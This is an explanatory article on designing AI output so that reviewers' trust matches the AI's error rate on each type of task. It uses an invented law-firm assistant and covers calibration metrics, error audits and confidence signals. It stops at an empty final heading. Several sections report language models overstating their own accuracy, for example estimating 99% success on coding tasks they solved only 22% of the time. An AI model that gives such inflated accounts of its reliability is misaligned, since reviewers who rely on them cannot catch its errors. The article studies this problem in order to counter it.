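# Designing AI output so that reviewers trust it as much as its error rate on each kind of task warrants

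## What it means for trust to match error rates

Many organisations now have an AI system draft work and a person, the reviewer, decide whether to use it. For instance, a lawyer who gets a contract summary from a language model (an AI system that produces text) has to accept it, correct it or throw it away. Reviewers seldom have time to redo the whole job, so they decide how closely to check partly on impressions, such as how finished the text looks or how well the system did last week. But good formatting can make reviewers check less closely without making the content more correct, and a system that rarely errs on one kind of work may err constantly on another.

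The design problem is to present output so that a reviewer trusts it about as much as the system's error rate on that type of task warrants. A task type is a class of work that the reviewer can recognise before knowing the answer, and within which the system's error rate is roughly stable. For example, copying dates out of contracts and judging how risky a contract is for the client are different task types.

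### Trust and reliance

The idea that trust should match capability predates language models. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, drew it from earlier studies of autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. People who trust a system too much miss its failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust wastes a useful system, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

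Lee and See also distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. For a reviewer, trust is the belief about how likely the output is to be right, and reliance is whether the reviewer then accepts it. Lee and See define trust more broadly, as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. The narrower definition is useful because it lets one compare trust with a measured error rate.

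A reviewer's belief about how likely an output is to be right does not by itself determine whether she checks it. A reviewer with ten minutes to a deadline may accept a summary she doubts. Another may check every date, even though he expects nearly all of them to be right, because one wrong filing date could lose the case.

Studies differ on how closely people's trust in automation matches their dependence on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations and found them low on average, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust scores and their tendency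 to follow the AI's recommendation, but this still explains only about 18% of the variation in that tendency.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case. In its first experiment, students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer every time. In the fifth conversation, 61% of them still switched to the chatbot's answer. Afterwards, this group rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 in the group whose chatbot had been right all four times. The 61% overstates the chatbot's influence, because the fifth question was always one the student felt unsure about, and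 the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, a low opinion of the chatbot did not stop students from following it. A firm that only asks its reviewers how much they trust a system therefore does not know what output they accept.

### One assistant, three error rates

Suppose a law firm uses a document-review assistant that does three kinds of work. The firm, the assistant and all its figures are invented.

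| Task type | Outputs per week | Error rate | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs a reviewer expects at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date extractions | 500 | 2% | 10 | 50 |
| Clause summaries | 300 | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| Risk assessments | 200 | 30% | 60 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 100 |

A reviewer who knows only that the assistant is wrong 10% of the time has an accurate figure that can still mislead her about particular kinds of task. She will expect a third of the actual number of errors in the risk assessments and five times the actual number in the dates. Her expectation is right for clause summaries only because their error rate happens to equal the average.

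The mistake costs something. Say she has time to check 200 outputs a week, and that a check always finds the error if there is one. If she spreads the checks evenly over everything, she finds about 20 of the 100 errors. If she spends them all on the risk assessments, she finds 60. (In practice a risk assessment takes longer to check than a date, so the gain per hour would be smaller.)

She lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because she bases her trust on the system as a whole instead of the particular function she is using. They also describe temporal specificity, meaning that trust should change when the system's capability changes, as it might when a supplier replaces the underlying model. People don't naturally do either, since they tend to carry trust from one task to the next.

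Error rates can vary as widely between real tasks as they do in the invented firm. In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), the legal-software company Onit compared six models on finding 26 items of information in contracts. It measured them by F1, a score that is 1 for perfect work and falls when a model misses something or reports something wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.98 on the names of the parties and 0.48 on the annual contract value. Dates were harder than in the invented firm, and no model scored above 0.74 on the date of signing. The test used only 24 contracts, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.98 and 0.48.

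### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, measured as the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, measured as the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Checking a correct date and then accepting it is neither, but it takes time, which a designer should count separately.

We need to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because the accuracy of final work can hide a reviewer's failure to catch errors. A reviewer who accepts all 1,000 of the assistant's outputs produces work that is 90% correct. Her under-reliance is zero because she rejects no correct outputs, but her over-reliance is 100% because she accepts every wrong one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI and found that 16 reported the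 accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance.

A known objection to the two shares is that a reviewer who accepts a right answer may already have thought the same, rather than having judged the output well. Raees and Papangelis describe one remedy, which is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's and then look only at the cases where the two differ. That suits a laboratory, but in document review the assistant is meant to save people from doing the work beforehand, so a firm can usually get only the unadjusted shares.

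### Calibration and discrimination

Besides having an error rate for each type of task, the assistant may attach a confidence signal to each answer, a number or phrase meant to show how likely that answer is to be right. This signal can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right, and likewise at every other level, the signal is perfectly calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. In the notation of Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*:

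$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the share right in that bin. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

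$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W} \sum_{i=1}^{N_R} \sum_{j=1}^{N_W} \Bigl[ I(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} I(c_i = c_j) \Bigr]$$

$N_R$ and $N_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their confidences, and $I$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

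In 20 of the invented risk assessments, the assistant marks ten answers "90%" and gets eight right, and marks the other ten "70%" and gets six right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.10 in both bins, so it is somewhat overconfident and its ECE is 0.10. For AUROC, pairing each of the 14 right answers with each of the 6 wrong ones gives 84 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 32 pairs, the wrong one does in 12, and the two tie in 40. Counting each tie as half gives (32 + 20) / 84, or about 0.62, which is not much better than guessing.

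Lowering every figure by ten points fixes calibration, bringing ECE to zero, but does not improve discrimination. AUROC stays at 0.62 because the order of the answers has not changed.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe an extreme case in which a system reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and share right are both 0.6, so ECE is zero and calibration is perfect. A reviewer with 100 such answers knows that about 40 are wrong but not which ones. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so AUROC is 0.5 if ties count as half, as they do in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026). The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives ties no credit and would score this system at 0, as if it ranked every answer backwards. That formula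 would also score too low any signal with only a few levels, such as "low", "medium" and "high", because many pairs would tie.

Both measures apply to people too. Steyvers and colleagues had participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information in the models' probabilities did not reach the readers.

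### The right average and the right ranking

A designer therefore has two goals. The first is for reviewers' average trust to match the accuracy of each task type. The firm's reviewers should expect 98 in 100 dates, 90 in 100 summaries and 70 in 100 risk assessments to be right. The second is for reviewers to trust answers within a task type according to how likely each is to be right, so that the risk assessments they doubt most are the ones most likely to be wrong.

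Calibration figures pooled across tasks can hide errors on each kind of task. If the assistant marked all 1,000 outputs "90%", its ECE for the week would be zero, although it would understate its accuracy on dates by 8 points and overstate its accuracy on risk assessments by 20. Reviewers may not learn the true rates by using the system, so somebody has to measure the rates and tell them. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, participants took a consistently wrong chatbot's answer 48% of the time and a consistently right chatbot's answer 38% of the time.

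A reviewer who knows how often a system is right on average still can't tell from that which of its outputs are wrong. If a reviewer correctly believes that 70% of 200 risk assessments are right, and accepts 70% of them at random, they let through 42 of the 60 wrong ones and reject 42 of the 140 right ones. Jones and colleagues saw something similar with a chatbot that had been right four times out of four. When it then argued for a false answer, students adopted that answer in 96% of cases, though there were only 24 cases. The students' confidence in the chatbot's record was reasonable enough, but they had no way of telling that this answer was an exception.

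Pooling task types can also hide a failure of ranking, which is easier to miss. Suppose the assistant labels each output only with the true accuracy rate for its task type: "98%" on every date, "90%" on every summary and "70%" on every risk assessment. Over the whole week, its AUROC is 0.79. Yona and colleagues put published values for factual questions mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, so this would look like a decent confidence signal. But within each task type the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because every output gets the same label. The 0.79 comes entirely from differences in difficulty between task types.

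Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, which studies systems that predict when a coding agent (an AI program that works through a task in many steps) is about to fail. A predictor that used only each task's failure rate, and no data from the attempt in progress, scored up to 0.945 on attempts pooled across tasks but 0.5 on attempts at the same task. Predictors that did use data from the attempt scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task in its early stages. These results may somewhat understate how useful confidence signals are in document review, because a "task" in that study is one specific programming problem, tried repeatedly. A task type such as risk assessment includes both easy and hard contracts, so a signal that only picked out the hard ones would already help a reviewer.

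How well a signal ranks answers can depend on the kind of question. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 language models to answer up to 1,500 exam questions each and give a confidence figure for each answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.71, but it scored 0.89 on applied and professional subjects and 0.49, no better than guessing, on natural science. Cacioli warns that most single-model profiles are too noisy to rely on, though here the margins of error for the two subject areas are far from overlapping. A law firm's signal could similarly rank clause summaries well and risk assessments hardly at all, so the firm has to calculate AUROC separately for each task type.

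## Measuring the error rate for each task type

A real law firm would have to measure its assistant's errors to learn that the assistant gets 2% of dates, 10% of clause summaries and 30% of risk assessments wrong. It would sort the assistant's work into types, decide what counts as an error, have someone check a random sample of each type, and calculate each type's error rate with a margin of error. It would repeat the measurement whenever the system or the work changed.

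### Sorting the work

Reviewers have to recognise a task type before they know the answer, so types should be defined by things anyone can see at the start, such as what the assistant had to produce, how long the contract is, or whether it is a clean file or a scan. "Difficult contracts" is a bad type if people only discover the difficulty by finding mistakes, because its error rate would be high by definition and reviewers couldn't use it to judge the next contract.

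The firm won't know at first which of these features affect accuracy. It can start with a few broad task types, record the other features for every output it checks, and later see which ones correlate with errors.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Errors are harder to define in risk assessments than in dates, because two competent lawyers may rate the same contract differently. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, describe the same problem in factual quizzes, where a grader whose answer key lists only some of the right answers marks the others as false. If the firm's auditor counts every departure from one partner's rating as an error, some of the 30% will be assessments that another partner would have approved. The auditor should write down the range of acceptable answers before looking at the output,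 and a second lawyer should judge some of the same contracts to show how often the two disagree.

The auditor should also record how serious each error is. Suppose 60 of 200 sampled risk assessments are wrong, and 12 of those 60 errors would have changed the advice to the client. The overall error rate is 30%, but a reviewer may care more about the rate of serious errors, which is 6%.

### Drawing and judging the sample

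The sample should be drawn at random from all the assistant's output for that task type, including output that reviewers accepted without comment. The auditor shouldn't see the assistant's confidence or the reviewer's decision, since either could sway the verdict. Ideally, the auditor works out the answer from the contract before reading the assistant's answer.

Rare errors are easy to miss even in an audit. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which reports a field experiment, found that people who label data underestimate rare cases, and that simply combining several people's labels does not cure it. An auditor who has just seen 40 correct dates may likewise pass over a wrong one. The firm can measure this by adding seeded errors, which are known mistakes, to the sample and counting how many the auditor catches. (It then leaves them out of the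 error rate.) If $r$ is the share of wrong outputs that the auditor marks wrong, and $f$ is the share of right outputs that the auditor marks wrong, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true error rate from the measured rate by accounting for the auditor's own mistakes. If the auditor catches 80% of wrong dates and never marks a right one wrong, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5%. If the auditor also marks 1% of right dates wrong, the true rate is only about 1.3%, and about half of the dates marked wrong are actually right. When errors are rare, it is therefore worth having a second person check everything the auditor marked wrong.

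An AI model can do some of the judging if people check it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark answers and compared 300 of its judgments with people's. Agreement was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. But that task, matching a name to a list, is much easier than judging a risk assessment, so the firm can't assume the same agreement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) adds that a labelling model may make more mistakes on some items than on others. The firm should therefore check the model on a random sample drawn the same way as the audit, because examples that happened to be at hand may give the wrong error rates for the audit.

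### Putting an interval around the rate

Say the firm draws its samples from the last three months of work and gets these results:

| Task type | Outputs checked | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date extractions | 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Clause summaries | 100 | 10 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| Risk assessments | 200 | 60 | 30% | 24.1% to 36.7% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals. If the firm drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

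$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the risk assessments this comes to (0.3096 ± 0.0642) / 1.0192, or 0.241 and 0.367.

The textbook interval, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, is simpler, but it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and fails on small samples. For the dates it runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although no error rate can be negative. If the auditor had found no errors in 50 dates, it would have put the error rate at exactly zero, while the Wilson interval would still have reached up to 7.1%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both intervals on simulated data. With 100 items, 95% textbook intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method both did well, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend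 either.

One error in 50 dates doesn't show that the dates are reliable, because the true rate could be 10%. With 10 errors in 500, the interval would narrow to between 1.1% and 3.6%. The task type that seems safest therefore needs the largest sample if the firm wants to let reviewers check it lightly. A much smaller sample can show that a task type is unreliable. With 15 errors in 50 risk assessments, the interval would run from 19% to 44%, and even 19% is too high for light checking.

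These calculations assume that errors are independent. That assumption fails if an auditor opens ten contracts and checks five dates in each, since one bad scan could spoil all five. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions grouped like this, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. It is easier to avoid the grouping by drawing 50 dates at random from the three months' 6,500, because most will then come from different contracts.

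### How finely to divide

Broad task types can hide differences in error rate that matter to reviewers. Suppose 140 of the 200 risk assessments concerned contracts under domestic law and 28 of those were wrong, while 32 of the 60 under foreign law were wrong. The error rates are 20% and 53%, with intervals of 14% to 27% and 41% to 65%. A reviewer who knows only the overall error rate of 30% will trust the foreign-law assessments far too much. The firm should split the type by governing law, which a reviewer can see before she reads the assessment.

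But if the firm divided the same 200 assessments into 20 types of ten, a type with three errors would have an interval of 11% to 60% for its error rate. Chance alone would also make some types look more reliable than others. Even if every type had a true error rate of 30%, about three of the 20 would show one error or none, and about one would show six or more. The firm should split a type only if both new types would have enough cases. If it found the split by searching through the results, it should also confirm the difference on a fresh sample.

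### Common mistakes

The easiest audit checks only the output that reviewers have already rejected, and it gives the wrong error rate. Suppose reviewers reject 50 of 200 risk assessments, and 30 of those 50 are wrong, as are 30 of the 150 they accept. The true error rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. An auditor who checks only the rejected assessments gets 60% by dividing the 30 errors found by 50, or 15% by dividing them by 200.

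Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that Begg and Greenes described it in 1983, for cases where doctors establish the true diagnosis only in patients they select for a definitive test. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) makes a similar point about data labelled by an AI system. Reading a sample of the flagged records takes little effort and shows how many are false alarms, but somebody has to read unflagged records to learn how many cases the system missed.

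Another mistake is to pool the task types. The firm's auditors found 71 errors in 350 outputs, or 20%, but that figure is high only because they checked so many risk assessments. Weighting each task type's error rate by its volume for the week gives the correct overall rate of 10%. Even the correct rate depends on the mix of work. If the firm handled 300 dates, 300 summaries and 400 risk assessments a week, the overall rate would rise to 15.6% even if the rate for each task type stayed the same.

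Wang and colleagues calculate their scores separately for each of six subject areas and then average the six, because pooling would let large, easy areas hide failures in the hard ones. If the firm averaged its three task types the same way, it would get an error rate of 14%, which doesn't describe any of them.

A published benchmark score is also weak evidence of a firm's own error rate. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of four models on nine benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87% on MMLU-Pro and 67% on SuperGPQA, a 20-point difference, though both consist of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A model's accuracy on another organization's contracts could likewise differ widely from its accuracy on the firm's own.

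Published results are more useful for guessing which kinds of work will be harder. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested 33 models on kinds of image task such as counting objects and reading text. They compared the kinds in pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a bigger gap in accuracy. In 94% of these weighted comparisons, the kind with the lower average accuracy across other models was also the harder one for a given open model. All the models answered the same questions, so a firm with different documents should expect less accurate predictions, but such results can suggest which kinds of work to check first.

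### Measuring again after a change

An error rate applies only to the version of the system on which it was measured. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, Google's Gemini Flash improved from 83% to 89% on MMLU-Pro between versions 2.5 and 3.5, and from 25% to 80% on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps. AppWorld was the older model's worst benchmark of the nine, but the newer model scored lower on three others than on AppWorld. Reviewers who relied on the older model's results would have checked the wrong tasks most closely.

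The firm should measure the error rate again when the supplier replaces the model, when its own staff rewrite the prompts, or when the work within a type changes, for example when a new client sends scanned leases. It should not combine the old and new results. A small monthly sample would help to catch changes that nobody announced.

With small samples, however, the firm can detect only large changes. If 10 of 100 summaries were wrong before an update and 18 of 100 after it, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 18, so the update may have made no difference. Running both versions on the same contracts usually gives a more precise comparison, because a hard contract tends to be hard for both. The firm can start with the contracts from its last audit, since it already has the right answers for them. It also needs some new ones, in case staff adjusted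 the prompts to get the old ones right.

### Asking the model what it can do

An assistant may overestimate its success rate if asked which tasks it does well, though asking would be much less work than measuring. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of solving each one before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones, except within the Claude family.

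In a second experiment, each model considered 512 series of nine contracts. It earned a dollar for a correct program and lost one for a failure, and it could do only half the tasks. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted, yet by the ninth contract every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more over the series, but mainly because they turned down more contracts, as they became only slightly better at predicting which tasks they could do.

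In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

Later models have made similar mistakes on programming tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 difficult ones. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded on only 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex assessed its own finished work and estimated a 73% success rate, but the actual rate was 35%.

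*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found a smaller gap of 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2, a large open model, and a gap of 38 to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Both models estimated an 88% chance of solving one of the tasks. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Kim and Moon's study is closer to what the firm needs, because they asked about whole kinds of task and included newer models. The open models overestimated themselves on average, predicting 84% accuracy and reaching 72%. Two of the strongest commercial models underestimated themselves, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its overall accuracy almost exactly, at 86% against 87%, but the kind of task it predicted would be its worst was one of its best, with 94% right. Across the open models, predictions identified the harder of two kinds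 of task only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Models predicted their own accuracy better after seeing 15 of their past answers on each kind of task, marked right or wrong. Their average error fell from 22 points to 12, compared with 19 when they saw the same answers without marks. But the share of the 15 answers that were right was, on average, at least as accurate a prediction as the model's own, so a firm that has already marked the answers gains little by asking the model to predict its accuracy.

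A model that has its measured scores may not act on them either. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, gave 16 models their own scores by subject and then set them tasks that drew on their weak subjects. Having the scores did not significantly reduce how often the models attempted a task and got it wrong. When separate software used the scores to restrict what the models could attempt alone, this failure rate fell from 60% to 14%. Part of that drop comes from how Wang counted failures, since a task did not count as one if the model declined it or passed it to a tool.

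## Obtaining a confidence signal for each answer

The firm's audit showed that 30% of risk assessments are wrong, but a reviewer can't tell whether the one on her screen is among them. To judge that, she needs a confidence signal for each answer. The firm can get one by reading the model's internal probabilities, questioning the model, comparing repeated answers, or using a second model trained as a checker. Whoever trains the assistant can also reward it for stating its confidence accurately.

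### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. When the answer is a single token, such as "high" in a risk rating, the confidence signal can be that token's probability. For a longer answer, it can be the average probability of the answer's tokens. Using these probabilities adds almost no computation, since the model calculates them anyway, but the supplier has to release them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and could compare token probabilities with stated confidence for only three of them.

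Wording also distorts the signal. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris" or "It's Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Each wording has a lower probability than the answer itself, because the answer's probability is split between them.

A bigger problem is that many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning contains "so the risk is high", the token "high" is almost certain to follow, whether or not it is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the average token probability of the answer on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its AUROC was 0.72, the best of the seven signals they compared, but its ECE was 0.36. These probabilities ranked the answers fairly well but were far too high for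 nearly all of them. On mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.52.

### Asking whether the answer is true

One can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The confidence signal, called P(True), is the probability of the token "True". If the supplier doesn't release probabilities, one can ask several times and count how often the model replies "True", as Wang and colleagues did in one version of their test.

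The extra question roughly doubles the compute needed for an answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared signals on models that take both images and text. In one test, P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.78, while the confidence models stated in words or numbers was close to chance. But the result depends heavily on the questions. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), P(True) had an AUROC of 0.65 on one set of questions and 0.37 on another, so on the second set wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

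### Agreement among repeated samples

If the assistant gives the same answer every time, it is more likely to be right than if its answers vary. To use this, the firm would put the same question to the assistant several times, with the randomness of its output turned up enough for answers to differ, then group the answers by meaning and see how evenly they spread. The usual measure of spread is semantic entropy:

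$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Suppose ten assessments of one contract rate the risk "high" seven times, "medium" twice and "low" once. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 1.10 if they split evenly three ways, so a higher figure means less confidence. A simpler signal is the share in the largest group, here 70%.

Grouping is easy for dates and risk ratings. It is harder for clause summaries, because two summaries may give the same notice period but different penalties. Another model would have to compare them point by point, and it would sometimes be wrong. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation* reports that five samples take 6 times as much as a single answer, and ten take 11 times as much.

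Certain conditions must hold before the share in the largest group can be treated as the probability that its answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 tests of this with different models, question sets and styles of answer. Base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Their explanation is that miscalibration makes a base model worse at predicting text. Suppose the model gives one answer 70% of the probability on a class of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would improve its predictions, so training tends to close the gap.

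This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. That is plausible for a question about a capital city but much less so for a mathematics problem that takes ten steps. Base models did lose their calibration when they reasoned through mathematics. They became underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right even when it was only slightly more common than the next. Models with further training as assistants were often miscalibrated too, usually towards overconfidence. A law firm's assistant will almost certainly have had such training and may well reason before answering, so the firm shouldn't assume that an answer given seven times out of ten has a 70% chance of being right.

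### Confidence in words or numbers

The easiest way to get a confidence signal is to have the assistant state its confidence along with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability that their answer was correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained what some of the numbers meant (50 for a coin flip, for example). In risk assessment, the prompt should also define what counts as correct, such as a rating within the range the firm's auditor would accept.

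The way a model is asked to answer can greatly affect how often it expresses false certainty. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, short stories with a question that the story might or might not settle. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and is known not to be in the white one, so the model should express uncertainty when asked whether it is in the blue one. Across 300 unsettled cases, the model expressed false certainty in 14% when it could answer with words such as "is" or "might", in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, even though any rating below 5 counted as uncertain.

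The researchers then looked for the cause inside the model and found a small set of features that made uncertain wording more likely. When they suppressed the top 20, the model stopped expressing uncertainty, even where it had done so correctly. Suppressing the features most specific to certainty had no such effect, which suggests that the model uses certain wording by default and hedges only when the uncertainty features are active enough. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the wording test but only 1 of 241 in the numerical test.

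Because this was a small model with its reasoning switched off, the percentages may not apply to the assistant a law firm would buy. The firm should still test the assistant's confidence signal in the form reviewers will see, because a model that uses "might" sensibly may still rate nearly everything 5 out of 5.

### How stated confidence varies by task

Michael and colleagues' study is the broadest test of models' stated confidence across task types, though its newest models date from 2025. Over six question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, which were hard for them, and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

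Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a set in which they could change difficulty alone. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real chance from US government life tables. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models were 34% confident on average and had a 10% chance of being right. For guesses within 20 years, they were 81% confident and had a 92% chance. The models adjusted their confidence too little as the task got harder, as psychologists have long known people do.

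Models that reason before answering did much better. The correlation between their stated confidence and their real chance of being correct averaged 0.94, against 0.48 for the others, and their average ECE was 0.04, against 0.15. LifeEval is a favourable test, though, because the difficulty is apparent from the question, whereas a contract with a badly drafted indemnity clause may look like any other.

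ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.10, as did a person with internet access. Five models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.37 even though Google had released it fairly recently. It was very overconfident on spatial reasoning and on recalling particular words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having seen the thing in question.

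*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the most relevant test for a law firm. Models searched a folder of invented financial documents and answered questions that required linking two to five pieces of information. When the folder held only the documents with the answer, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, and 83% of them were right. Its accuracy was 100% on questions with two links and 67% on those with five, so its confidence barely reflected how difficult the questions were.

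Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a more useful signal. It was right 95% of the time when its stated confidence was 90% or more, and 65% of the time when its stated confidence was 80% to 89%. The test used only 41 questions, each asked three times, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their phrasing. The two models still differed enough to show that a firm needs to test the particular model it uses.

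### A separately trained checker

A checker is a second model that reads the question and the answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. To train one, the firm would need many past answers marked right or wrong. Damani and colleagues trained one on data from about 20,000 questions, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter base model that they had separately trained to produce the answers. On new questions of the same kind, one version of the checker had an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.50 and 0.37 for the answering model's own stated confidence. On six other sets of questions, the checker's AUROC fell to 0.58 and its ECE rose to 0.24.

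A version that takes less compute, called a probe, applies a simple formula to the answering model's internal state. It requires access to that state, and its AUROC was only 0.55 in the same tests.

The firm's 350 audited outputs are far too few to train a checker like Damani and colleagues', but the firm could prompt an existing model to check each answer and state its confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on judging whether a text is faithful to its source, which resembles checking a clause summary. Newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models gave verdicts that agreed better with their stated confidence than older models did. This makes the confidence easier to interpret, but a consistent checker can still be wrong.

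Models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions, which limits the benefit of using a checker from another company. Sánchez compared models from six companies in pairs and found an average correlation of 0.43 in which questions they got right, or 0.21 after correcting some of the grading.

### Training that rewards accurate confidence

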